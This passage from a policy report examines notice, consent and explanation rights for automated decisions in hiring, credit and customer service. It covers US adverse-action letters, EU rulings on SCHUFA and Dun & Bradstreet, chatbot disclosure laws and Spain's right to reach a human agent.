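Connecticut has chosen notice as well. From October 2027, employers there will have to disclose the tool's name, its purpose, the kinds of personal data it analyses and the sources of those data. Earlier versions of the bill would also have required employers to tell people about a right to opt out and give the main reasons for an adverse decision, but the legislature removed both requirements. Connecticut also lets courts consider an employer's testing for bias when deciding discrimination claims, which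 gives employers a reason to test their tools that a notice requirement alone would not.

### Lawsuits by applicants who were never told

Applicants have sometimes had to work out for themselves that software had rejected them. In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle an EEOC case alleging that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 and over and men aged 60 and over. One applicant had applied twice with different birth dates and got an interview only with the more recent date. She would not have learned about the age limit from a notice that "we use automated tools."

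Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at employers using software from Workday, a large supplier of human resources systems, and that they all turned him down. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let him pursue discrimination claims against Workday itself, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join an age discrimination claim. Workday denies that its software discriminates.

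Mobley's claim could help applicants more than any number of individual opt-outs, because it concerns one system that may have caused rejections by many employers. But Mobley sued only after years of unexplained rejections, and a class-action waiver in an employer's application terms could prevent applicants from bringing similar claims together.

In a lawsuit filed in California in January 2026, two applicants allege that Eightfold AI, which scores candidates for large employers, compiled reports on them without the notices and opportunities to correct errors that the federal law on consumer reports requires. Eightfold disputes this and says it uses information that applicants share or its customers provide. If the claim succeeds, applicants could gain the right to see and challenge what a vendor has compiled about them. The vendor would also have to ask their permission, which is probably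 the easiest of these duties to meet with a form.

### The five conditions for job applicants

The table applies the test to a notice under Local Law 144, consent under the Illinois video law and the choice of interviewer in the PSG experiment.

| Condition | New York City notice | Illinois video consent | Choice of interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person is told | Often only on a page that is hard to find | Yes, before the interview | Yes |
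| The person understands | Seldom | Partly, if the explanation is good | Partly, including that a human decides |
| The person can refuse at tolerable cost | Only if the employer offers an alternative | Not if refusing ends the application | Yes, unless the choice counts against them |
| The organisation treats the person differently | Only if it agrees to | It may not use AI analysis, but need not offer another interview | Yes, a human conducts the interview |
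| Many refusals or complaints alter the system | No requirement | No requirement | Only if the company acts on the results |

Even a well-informed applicant would find it hard to choose between software and a recruiter. Local Law 144 requires an audit of the software but not of the people who would otherwise do the screening. An applicant might see that a tool has an impact ratio of 0.85 and ask for a human, without knowing that the company's recruiters would produce a ratio of 0.70. To make the choice useful, an employer would need to publish the same figures for both.

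The choice in the PSG experiment meets most of the conditions because the company had recruiters ready to interview anyone who asked. Keeping those recruiters available is expensive, and an employer that bought the software to save on recruiters may not want to do it. The employer could instead have a person make every decision, which participants in the experiment by Wang and colleagues valued more than an opt-out. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* also gives encouraging evidence for adding a human later, describing two studies which found that a manager's review after an AI rejection improved applicants' opinion of the employer. Neither finding shows that the reviewers corrected many mistakes, and a manager who approves every rejection could improve applicants' opinion just as much.

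Local Law 144 led at least one employer to stop using automated screening tools for jobs in New York City, without any applicant having to refuse them. The company told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it had stopped to comply with the law, but that it uses automated tools elsewhere. The law does not require anyone to check whether the new screening is fairer.

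## Banking: account terms, credit scoring and the duty to give reasons

American lenders must give their reasons for rejecting a loan application, which few employers must do for a job application. This duty applies regardless of what the applicant signed. Lenders also collect permissions in advance, but these have less effect than someone reading the forms would expect.

### What a borrower agrees to

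Bank paperwork mixes several kinds of permission. To give invented but typical examples, an account agreement might include "We may use automated systems to manage your account," and a loan application might add "You authorise us to obtain your credit report" and "You agree to share transaction data from your other accounts."

The sentence about automated systems is blanket consent because it covers both the program that blocks a stolen card and the one that cuts a customer's credit limit.

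The authorisation for a credit report is more specific, but the check is usually lawful without it. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), the main US law on credit reports, a lender doesn't need separate written permission to obtain a report on a credit applicant, although an employer does need it to obtain a report. If an applicant crossed out the authorisation, the check would still be legal, but the lender might reject the form.

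Sharing account data is closer to a real choice, because a lender generally can't see an applicant's records at another bank until the applicant connects the account. Someone with a short credit history may gain from sharing if the records show a steady income. But refusing can end the application. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the credit refusal rule, a lender that lacks enough data to decide may reject the application as incomplete. If an applicant expressly withdraws, the lender doesn't have to send a notice, so someone who withdraws because they distrust the software never learns what it would have decided.

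A borrower's rights can also depend on where the lender got its information. *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026) gives the example of rental history. If a credit reporting agency supplied the record, the borrower can see it and dispute it. If the landlord supplied it directly, the borrower can ask the lender what kind of information it relied on. If the borrower supplied the rent receipts, the FCRA gives them neither right, but the lender must still give its reasons for a refusal.

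### The notice after a refusal

The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. The CFPB's Regulation B sets out the details. For an ordinary consumer loan, the adverse action notice works as follows:

1. The applicant supplies everything the lender normally considers, which completes the application.
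2. The lender has 30 days to tell the applicant its decision.
3. If it refuses, it either states its reasons or tells the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days. It must answer such a request within 30 days.
4. The reasons must be specific and must be the main ones. "You did not meet our internal standards" is not enough, and neither is "You did not reach our qualifying score."

The CFPB's commentary adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may list "length of residence" in a letter without saying whether the applicant had lived there too briefly.

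A bank must still give reasons when a human takes part in the decision, whereas under Article 22 of the GDPR human involvement can remove that duty. If a score puts an application in a "gray band" and a loan officer then refuses it, the refusal letter must give reasons from both the scoring and the officer's assessment. A bank must also give reasons when it cuts one customer's existing credit limit, but not when it makes the same change to substantially all accounts of that type, even if a new model prompted the change.

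The FCRA requires a separate disclosure when a lender relied on a credit report. The lender must name the agency that supplied the report and disclose any credit score it used, along with up to four key factors that lowered the score (five if one is the number of recent credit checks). According to Credit Plainly's consumer guide *Adverse Action Notice*, the applicant then has 60 days to request a free copy of the report. Lenders often put the FCRA and ECOA disclosures in one letter, but listing the factors behind a credit score does not satisfy ECOA, because the lender may have refused for another reason, such as the age of the car the applicant wanted to buy.

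### From a refusal to a new decision

Suppose Ana applies for a car loan. The lender's software gives points for four factors, and an applicant needs 200 to pass. The table compares Ana's points with the two averages that the commentary suggests for choosing the reasons.

| Factor | Ana | Average of applicants who only just passed | Ana's shortfall | Average of all applicants | Ana's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
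| Late payments | 20 | 60 | 40 | 70 | 50 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 45 | 15 | 50 | 20 |
| Share of credit limits in use | 45 | 55 | 10 | 75 | 30 |
| Income | 65 | 50 | None | 55 | None |
| Total | 160 | 210 | | 250 | |

Ana is 40 points short. A lender that compares her with people who only just passed would list late payments as the main reason, followed by the length of her credit history. A lender that compares her with everyone would also list late payments first, but followed by how much of her credit she is using. The commentary accepts both methods, so two lenders with identical software could lawfully send Ana different letters.

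Her letter lists "delinquent credit obligations" and "length of credit history". Ana has never missed a payment, so she requests her credit report and finds two late payments on a store card that belongs to someone with a similar name. She disputes them with the agency, which usually has 30 days to investigate and must pass the dispute to the store. The store cannot confirm that the card is hers, so the agency deletes the entry.

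The lender doesn't have to reopen the old application, so Ana applies again. With the late payments gone, she scores 62 points for that factor instead of 20. Her total rises to 202, and she gets the loan.

The letter helped Ana by showing her where to look, and other lenders that use the same agency will see the correction too. But she could dispute only facts about herself. Her credit history really is short, and if the lender gives that factor far too much weight, neither law lets her dispute the weighting.

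### How often disputes succeed

The best-known evidence on disputes is a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study in which about 1,000 people reviewed their credit reports with the researchers' help. About a quarter found an error that might affect their credit score. Four in five of those who filed a dispute had a report changed. About 13% of all participants saw their score change, and about 5% moved into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper car loan.

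That is a much better result than most customers get from reading a consent clause, but the study probably overstates how well people do on their own, since participants had someone to explain the reports and point out possible errors. A changed report also doesn't prove that the borrower was right, because agencies must delete information they cannot verify. In a 2015 follow-up, most participants whose disputes remained unresolved still believed their reports contained a mistake.

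The CFPB reported in 2012 that people had contacted the three national credit reporting agencies about eight million times in the previous year to dispute their reports. It estimated that no more than about one in five consumers obtained a copy of their report each year. These figures are old, and getting free credit reports online has since become easier. Still, they suggest that disputes are frequent enough to expose a company that regularly reports wrong information.

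Disputes mainly find errors that hurt borrowers, because a borrower whose report omits a missed payment has no reason to complain. They also work less well if the credit agency merely asks the company that supplied the information whether it is accurate. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the bureau's 2022 guidance on reasonable investigations as withdrawn in May 2025.

### Giving reasons for a complex model

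Ana's lender could compare points factor by factor because its software added them up. Many machine-learning models have no list of points for each factor. A short credit history might count heavily against someone with a low income and hardly at all against someone with a high one, so the lender needs another program to estimate how much each factor contributed to a refusal.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues compared popular methods of explaining models' decisions on several datasets, including one on German credit applicants, and found that the methods often disagreed about which features mattered most. A lender could therefore honestly report the reasons its explanation program produced, even though another program might have produced different ones. In more encouraging research published the same year, the non-profit FinRegLab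 and academics at Stanford found that some tools could reliably identify features behind refusals, although none was best in every case.

The CFPB addressed complex models twice. In May 2022, it confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). According to Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022), using a model may itself be illegal if it is so complex that the lender can't say why it refused someone.

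In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on its sample checklist if the real reason for a decision was missing. If an algorithm turned someone down because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague. If a bank cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague as well, and the bank would likely have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods.

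The American Bankers Association complained to the CFPB that the bureau had released its 2023 circular without consulting the industry, and offered the comments it would have made if asked.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. In the withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), acting director Russell Vought wrote that the bureau would issue guidance only where it was necessary and would reduce the burden on companies, and that it was cutting its enforcement to what statutes required. The notice called the withdrawals "not necessarily final", but Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both circulars as withdrawn on 2 April 2026.

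After the withdrawals, the statute still requires lenders to give specific reasons, and the commentary still requires those reasons to be accurate, even when lenders use complex models. Rejected applicants can sue under ECOA themselves, and lawyers can still cite the reasoning in the old circulars. But lenders face less risk of CFPB enforcement, because the bureau said it did not intend to prioritise action against companies that ignored the withdrawn guidance while its review continued.

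A truthful letter can still be hard to use. An applicant who reads "number of recent inquiries" may not know that applying to several lenders caused them, or whether waiting six months would help. Lenders don't have to test whether applicants understand their letters. Applicants would often find it more useful to know what would have changed the decision, and European law comes closer to requiring lenders to tell them.

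### SCHUFA and when a score becomes a decision

For European borrowers, the problem was instead finding out who owed them an explanation. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells these scores to banks and other businesses. After a lender refused a woman a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA, she asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and delete entries she believed were wrong.

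SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It called the individual factors and their weights a trade secret, and said its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection regulator in the state of Hesse declined to act on her complaint. She appealed, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the score alone could count as an automated decision under Article 22.

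If it could not, there would be a gap in the law. SCHUFA could refuse to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The CJEU closed that gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) by interpreting "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The calculation was automated, and according to the German court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. SCHUFA therefore makes an automated decision whenever its customers "draw strongly" on its scores.

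Under the ruling, Article 22 prohibits such scoring unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The judges left it to the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised the scoring. They also said the prohibition applies even if nobody invokes it, so a regulator can act without waiting for a borrower to object.

Consent could become more attractive to scoring companies if the other exceptions fail. A bank might add a box to its loan form that applicants tick to agree to automated scoring. But an applicant who can't get a loan anywhere without ticking it would have good grounds to argue that the consent was not freely given.

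Whether the ruling applies also depends on how much weight the lender gives the score. A bank that considers the score alongside an applicant's savings and employment, and often departs from it, may fall outside Article 22. Applicants can't easily find this out, because only the bank knows how often its staff depart from the score.

### Dun & Bradstreet and what an explanation must contain

In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment.

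Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good, but the refusal was apparently based on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month. In October 2019, an Austrian court found that the company had not explained itself properly. Vienna's city council then declined to enforce the judgment, saying the company had already done enough.

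She took the council to court, where an expert listed what she would need, including her data, the mathematical formula and the value assigned to her for each factor. The company would also have to provide scores it had calculated for other people in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The CJEU did not require all of this. The judges held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation", and that the company must describe, concisely and clearly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, however complex the system is. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not satisfy that right, because most people could not follow either. For a credit profile, the judges suggested, it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

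For Ana, such an explanation might read, "Without the two late payments, you would have scored 202 instead of 160, and you needed 200." She would learn much more from that than from "delinquent credit obligations." But applicants get the American letter without a legal fight, and it covers decisions by loan officers as well as software.

Under the ruling, if Dun & Bradstreet believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much she may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

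This lets a court compare the company's explanation with its records, a check that the American letter lacks. The check matters because the customer was rejected even though her disclosed score was very good. But the CJEU ruled in February 2025, more than five years after she had first won in Austria. Few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for that long, although her persistence produced a rule that applies across the EU.

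### Whether reasons reveal bias

A lender could send every rejected applicant an accurate letter even if its model were unfair to an entire group. Suppose it has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and its model approves 600 from the first and 400 from the second. Another model, which also considers rent payments, would approve 600 and 500 with no more defaults. The 600 rejected applicants in the second group might all get letters that truthfully list "length of credit history", but none of them could tell from the letter that the other model would have approved 100 more people from their group.

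Someone has to compare the models, and the second also needs careful testing. PYMNTS reports that in November 2026 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, warned that rent and employment records could act as proxies that lead to unfair lending.

Defenders of the American system can reply that letters were never meant to be the only way to detect unfair lending. Bank examiners and the lenders themselves test for unfair patterns, using data that no borrower has. For mortgages, lenders report applicants' race and sex. For most other loans, Regulation B generally bars them from asking, so testers estimate race from surnames and addresses. These estimates can be wrong about individuals but still reveal a large gap between groups.

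That was a good reply for decades, but federal policy has weakened it. Since 1977, Regulation B had referred to an "effects test", under which a lending policy could be illegal because of its results even if nobody intended to discriminate. The NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes how the CFPB removed the test in 2026, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* gives the effective date as 21 July. Deliberate discrimination remains illegal, but lenders rarely choose a model because it rejects more people from one group.

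The CFPB argues that ECOA, unlike the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, never allowed claims based on effects alone. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* quotes Brad Lipton, a former senior official at the bureau, who called the change "an open invitation" to big banks and technology companies to discriminate. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups challenged the rule in federal court on 29 October.

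Lenders still have some reason to test their models. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) advises against scrapping the tests, partly because rejected applicants may still try to bring claims based on discriminatory effects under ECOA itself, and courts may reject the CFPB's reading of it. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* notes that many states also recognise such claims under their own laws.

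It is less clear that examiners will press them to do it. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports criticism of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, says the OCC's AI framework ignores the fair-lending risk when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons.

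The duty to give reasons helps everyone in one respect. A lender must understand its model well enough to explain each refusal, which should keep some opaque models out of use whether or not anyone reads the letters. Lenders could also count how often they give each reason. If the share of letters citing "late payments" jumped from a tenth to a third in one week, faulty incoming data would be a likely cause. But ECOA doesn't require lenders to keep such a count or act on it.

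### The five conditions for borrowers

| Condition | Clause in the account terms | US notice and credit report dispute | EU right to an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person is told | Barely | Yes, of the main reasons, though not necessarily that AI was involved | Yes, with details on request |
| The person understands | No | Partly, since the letter need not explain how a factor counted | Better, if the company says what would have changed the result |
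| The person can refuse at tolerable cost | Only by going to another bank | No | Only if the company relies on consent |
| The organisation treats the person differently | No | Only if correcting the data changes the decision | A person must reconsider the decision on request, in most cases |
| Many refusals or complaints alter the system | No mechanism | Disputes can correct data, but the lender need not change its model | Regulators and courts can require changes, but slowly |

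Borrowers can seldom refuse credit scoring, and there is a good argument that they shouldn't be able to. If a patient declines an AI scribe, the doctor can type the notes instead, but a lender can't judge risk well if borrowers can hide their unpaid debts. Lenders would probably treat everyone who opted out as risky, or charge all borrowers more to cover the losses. A right to correct the record and contest the result suits credit better than a right to opt out.

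That right is much weaker when no one has applied for credit. If fraud-detection software freezes a customer's current account, ECOA doesn't require the bank to explain why, and the FCRA helps only if the bank relied on an outside report. Colorado's new act will help customers whom a bank refuses a new account (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). A freeze on an existing account is more urgent, because an innocent customer still needs to pay the rent and will probably have to start by ringing the bank. The bank may have good reason not to disclose how it detects fraud, since criminals would use the information.

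## Customer service: chatbot labels, recorded calls and reaching a person

A customer who phones her bank about a frozen account will probably hear that the call may be recorded, and an AI voice agent may then answer. If she uses the bank's app instead, she may see a chatbot label and a warning that the assistant can make mistakes. The bank treats her as having accepted all of this if she carries on, without asking her to agree.

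A caller who dislikes the bot knows what she wants instead, most likely a person who can unfreeze her account, whereas borrowers seldom have a better alternative to a credit score. The notices therefore help her mainly if the company employs enough people to answer and lets her reach them.

### Three common notices

A label such as "You are chatting with an AI assistant" lets a customer adapt by phrasing her question more simply, holding back private details and checking any answer that matters. She can also ask for a person, but the label doesn't require the company to provide one.

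She can do less when she hears "This call may be recorded". She can hang up and write a letter, or visit a branch if there is still one nearby. She could ask the agent to stop recording, though many agents probably can't.

The third notice is a disclaimer, such as "Our assistant may make mistakes. Please check important information." It effectively leaves the customer to catch the company's errors, though she doesn't know its rules. The notice applies equally to every answer, so she can't tell which ones are doubtful. If she checks with a member of staff, the bot hasn't saved anyone time. If she checks the website, she has to assume the website is right.

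### State laws on labelling chatbots

The European Union's AI Act already requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI. At least four American states have laws on labelling the bots that companies use with consumers. The table draws on the statutes of Utah and Maine and on DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026).

| State | When the company must disclose the bot | Timing | Main limit |
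|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, ordinary consumer transactions | When the customer clearly asks | On being asked | Covers only generative AI with unscripted answers |
| Utah, licensed occupations | In high-risk exchanges, such as those involving health data or financial advice | At the start | Does not cover ordinary retail |
| Maine | When a reasonable consumer might take the bot for a human | Not specified | No duty if the bot is obviously a bot |
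| New Jersey | When the bot is used to sell or advertise goods or real estate | At the start | Does not cover other services |
| California | When someone uses the bot to deceive people into a transaction | Not specified | Requires proof of intent, and applies only online |

Suppose an online shop calls its bot "Emma", gives it a photograph of a woman, and uses it to answer questions about late parcels. In Maine, the shop would probably be breaking the law. In New Jersey it might not be, because the customer has already bought the goods. California's law would apply only if the shop meant to deceive the customer about the bot to encourage a sale. In Utah, the shop would have to disclose the bot only if the customer asked. "Are you a real person?" should be clear enough to trigger that duty, but "Can somebody help me?" probably isn't.

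Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) protects a company from enforcement of this duty if its bot identifies itself at the start and throughout the conversation. Otherwise the state can fine the company up to $2,500 per violation. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the duty to answer when asked no longer covers dealings between businesses or sales of securities and insurance. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) makes a violation an unfair trade practice, and DLA Piper explains that nobody has to prove that a customer was misled.

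California's bot law covers only "online" bots, which appears to leave out voice agents on ordinary phone calls. An older California rule is stricter about some of these calls. It requires a company using an automatic dialling device to have a live human voice ask for consent before playing a prerecorded message, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. That consent is specific, but the rule was designed for recordings and may not fit a bot that converses. A bill to strengthen the online bot law has been stuck in committee since August 2025, according to LegiScan's *Bots* (2025).

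Legislators have since turned to companion chatbots. *Chatbot Laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counted 11 states that had passed laws on conversational AI by June 2026, with a twelfth awaiting its governor's signature. Most of these laws exempt customer service bots. In Georgia and Washington, a service bot can lose the exemption if it sustains a relationship with the customer or elicits an emotional response. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that Colorado's new act on automated decisions also excludes conversational systems that only provide information. The act would therefore not cover a bot that misstates a refund policy.

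The general ban on deceptive trade practices still applies everywhere in the United States. DLA Piper interprets it as requiring disclosure when customers wouldn't expect a bot and when knowing would probably affect their choices.

### What happens when customers know

Customers' choices can change a great deal when they know they are talking to a bot. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from chatbots or human workers, and varied whether and when the bot identified itself. The customers came from a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*.

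Bots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation that they were dealing with a bot cut the purchase rate by 79.7%. Customers who knew were curt and thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, even though it was just as competent as the undisclosed version.

The customers who declined may not have made better decisions. Some may have turned down a product that suited them because they disliked the caller. But their refusals are strong evidence that the information mattered to them, and a company that withheld it would have trouble arguing that it was immaterial.

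The result applies less to customer service. These were unsolicited sales calls, and customers lost nothing by hanging up. Someone with a frozen account has a strong reason to stay on the line.

The experiment is also several years old, and many more people now talk to AI regularly. Luo and colleagues found a smaller effect among customers with prior experience of AI, but newer evidence suggests that the effect has not faded. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, with more than 5,000 participants, in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust every time. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. The effect appeared even among people who used AI often, and adding that a human had reviewed the work did not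 remove it.

These experiments concerned people who used AI in their own work, and they may have lost some trust because others suspected them of taking a shortcut. A customer has less reason to feel cheated by a bot that tracks parcels. The researchers are unsure whether the loss of trust will last, according to the University of Arizona. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (2026), a study of AI in news writing, found that disclosure did not always reduce readers' trust and that the level of detail mattered.

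Applicants in the PSG hiring experiment knew from the start that an AI was interviewing them, and most of those given a choice preferred the AI. They wanted a job and expected a fair interview, whereas the people in the sales experiment had not asked for anything. When a customer calls for help and finds that the bot can provide it, disclosure probably still carries some penalty, but likely far less than 80%.

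### Why a company might disclose late

Even a much smaller drop in sales gives companies a reason not to disclose their bots. Suppose an undisclosed sales bot sells to 5% of the people it calls and earns $100 per sale, an average of $5 a call. If disclosure cuts sales by 80%, the average falls to $1, so the company earns $4 more per call by not disclosing. If the law required a label on every call and fined violators $2,500, the maximum in Utah, not disclosing would still be more profitable if the state fined fewer than one unlabelled call in 625.

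A company can also comply while keeping most of its sales. Luo and colleagues found that disclosing the bot later reduced the loss. But customers told at the end of a call can't use the information during the conversation. The law firm Wiley's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* (2026) notes that Maine's law doesn't specify when to disclose. The company can also word the disclosure ambiguously, since some customers could take "Hi, I'm Emma, your virtual assistant" to mean a person working from home.

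The risk of exposure gives companies a reason to disclose their use of AI. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when someone else revealed the use of AI than when the people using it disclosed it themselves. A bank that hopes to keep a customer for twenty years has more reason to label its bot than a company that will call her once. Requiring disclosure at the start, as New Jersey does, would also help careful companies, because their competitors could not gain by delaying it.

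### Companies that listen to the call

Businesses often send recorded calls to an outside vendor whose software analyses them and suggests replies to the agent. California's wiretapping law makes it illegal to read or learn the contents of a communication in transit without everyone's consent. This rule doesn't apply to a party to the conversation, so many lawsuits depend on whether the vendor counts as part of the business or as a third party.

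In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a vendor's software recorded visitors' activity on a website. A federal judge in California treated the vendor as an extension of the website's owner, much like a tape recorder. Nobody had alleged that the vendor used the data for itself. Under the stricter approach in *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), a vendor is a third party if it is capable of using the data for its own purposes, whether or not it does.

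That difference matters for AI because recorded conversations are useful for improving the software that analyses them. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had called companies including Verizon and Hulu sued Google over its call centre software. Google argued that it could not use the calls for its own purposes without its clients' permission. The judge let the case proceed because the callers had plausibly alleged that Google was capable of using them that way. Later that year, another judge let claims proceed against ConverseNow, whose AI assistant had taken a customer's order for a Domino's pizza.

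Companies reasonably object that almost any cloud service could misuse the data it handles, and that the capability test treats a vendor that keeps its promises like one that breaks them. But a caller can't see what happens to the recording, so if she had to prove misuse before suing, she would need records that only the vendor holds. It seems fair to let a case begin on the basis of capability and then examine what the vendor did.

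Plaintiffs who get past that first stage can still lose. In *Gutierrez v. Converse* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled for the shoe company Converse in a lawsuit about its website's chat feature, for lack of evidence that the vendor, Salesforce, had read the customer's messages in transit.

Consent could defeat these claims, so companies often point to the recording notice. Some courts may accept a general notice as consent to ordinary transcription. A company might also argue that "recorded for training purposes" covers training a vendor's model, but few callers would understand it that way.

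The easiest remedy is a longer message, such as "An outside company's AI will analyse this call and may use it to improve its products", but callers could still refuse only by hanging up. The capability test also gives companies a reason to make it technically impossible for the vendor to reuse the recordings, because the business then has a better defence that doesn't depend on the caller's consent. That change would protect every caller, including those who never listen to the message.

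### Bank chatbots

The CFPB found in a 2023 report that the ten largest American commercial banks all used chatbots. It cited estimates that 37% of the US population had used a bank's chatbot in 2022, and that chatbots saved about 70 cents per conversation compared with human agents.

A bot is a good way to check a balance in the middle of the night, but the bureau found more problems when customers had a complicated issue or a dispute. Some described "doom loops", in which a bot repeated the same unhelpful answers without offering a way to reach a person. Others received inaccurate information. The bureau relied partly on complaints, so its findings don't establish how often these problems occur.

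When a bot misunderstands a customer, it can also affect her legal rights. If she reports a payment she didn't make, federal rules generally give the bank ten business days to investigate, or longer if it provisionally returns the money. Suppose she types "there's a payment here that isn't mine", and the bot replies with a link to an article about pending transactions. She may believe she has reported the theft, while the bank has no record of a dispute. If someone is using her stolen card, her liability can increase the longer she takes to report it. A label on the bot wouldn't prevent this. The bank needs to test whether its bot recognises a dispute in the words customers use.

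Companies can also end up counting customers who never got help as successes. Many call centres track a bot's "containment rate", the share of conversations that end without a transfer to a person. Suppose 1,000 customers use a bot. It solves the problem for 600 and transfers 250, and the other 150 give up. The containment rate is 75%, although the bot helped only 60% of customers. Hiding the button for a human agent would raise the rate further. To learn from the customers who gave up, a company has to find out why they left, for instance by checking whether they rang again the next day.

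### The right to speak to a person

About 70% of Americans find automated phone systems more frustrating than human staff, according to CBS News (2025). In a survey that the research firm Gartner published in 2024, 64% of customers said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service, and their most common concern was that it would become harder to reach a person. Better software would not restore that option if companies removed it, though using a good bot might change some customers' minds.

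Spain has gone furthest in protecting customers' access to a person. Its Law 10/2025, published in the official gazette on 27 December 2025 (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025), covers providers of basic services such as energy, transport and post, as well as other consumer businesses that have at least 250 workers or exceed certain financial thresholds. These companies may not use automated answering as their only form of customer service, and their bots must let customers ask for a person at any moment, starting from the main menu.

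The company must answer 95% of these requests in under three minutes "on average". The wording leaves room for long waits. Suppose 100 customers ask for a person. The company answers 76 of them after one minute and 19 after ten minutes, and the other five never get through. Among the 95 it answered, the average wait is:

(76 × 1 + 19 × 10) / 95 = 2.8 minutes

On one reading of the law, the company has complied, even though almost a quarter of its customers waited ten minutes or never reached anyone. If the law instead requires that 95 in every 100 customers wait less than three minutes, the company has failed badly. Regulators will have to decide which reading applies.

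Other parts of the law make the right harder to evade. A call does not count as answered unless the customer can explain the problem and ask for a human agent. Companies may not disconnect callers because the queue is long. A customer unhappy with the agent can ask for a supervisor during the same call, and if none is available within three minutes, the company may call back the same working day. The company bears the burden of proving that it complied.

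If a customer complains by phone and expressly agrees to be recorded, the law also requires the company to record the call as proof of what she said and tell her how to access it. The company must keep the recording or a transcript at least until it has notified her of the outcome. Her consent therefore produces evidence she can use against the company, the reverse of the usual purpose of recording.

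Banks are a partial exception, because their own sector's rules take priority. According to the law's preamble, financial customers can't file formal complaints by phone because they have to supply contractual information. A Spanish bank customer may therefore benefit less from the new rules than an electricity customer with a billing problem.

California has created a narrower right for customers of food delivery platforms. Since January 2026, according to Sagarika (2026), platforms such as Uber Eats and DoorDash have had to provide a human representative when automation can't resolve a problem. Customer Experience Dive quotes Vasili Triant, whose company sells AI software for call centres, as saying the law should worry businesses whose customers can't get a simple refund. The law's weak point is deciding when the bot has failed, which Spanish customers don't have to show. A platform could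 treat a $3 credit for a missing $20 meal as a resolution, and the customer would have to argue the point with the bot.

Federal proposals have not yet given customers a general right to reach a person. In August 2024, the Biden administration announced plans for a rule that would let bank customers do so by pressing a single button, but the CFPB had not issued one when the administration left office. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, introduced by Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice in July 2025, would require companies to disclose their use of AI and immediately transfer customers who ask to a person in the United States. congress.wiki's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025) lists referral to a Senate committee as the bill's last recorded step.

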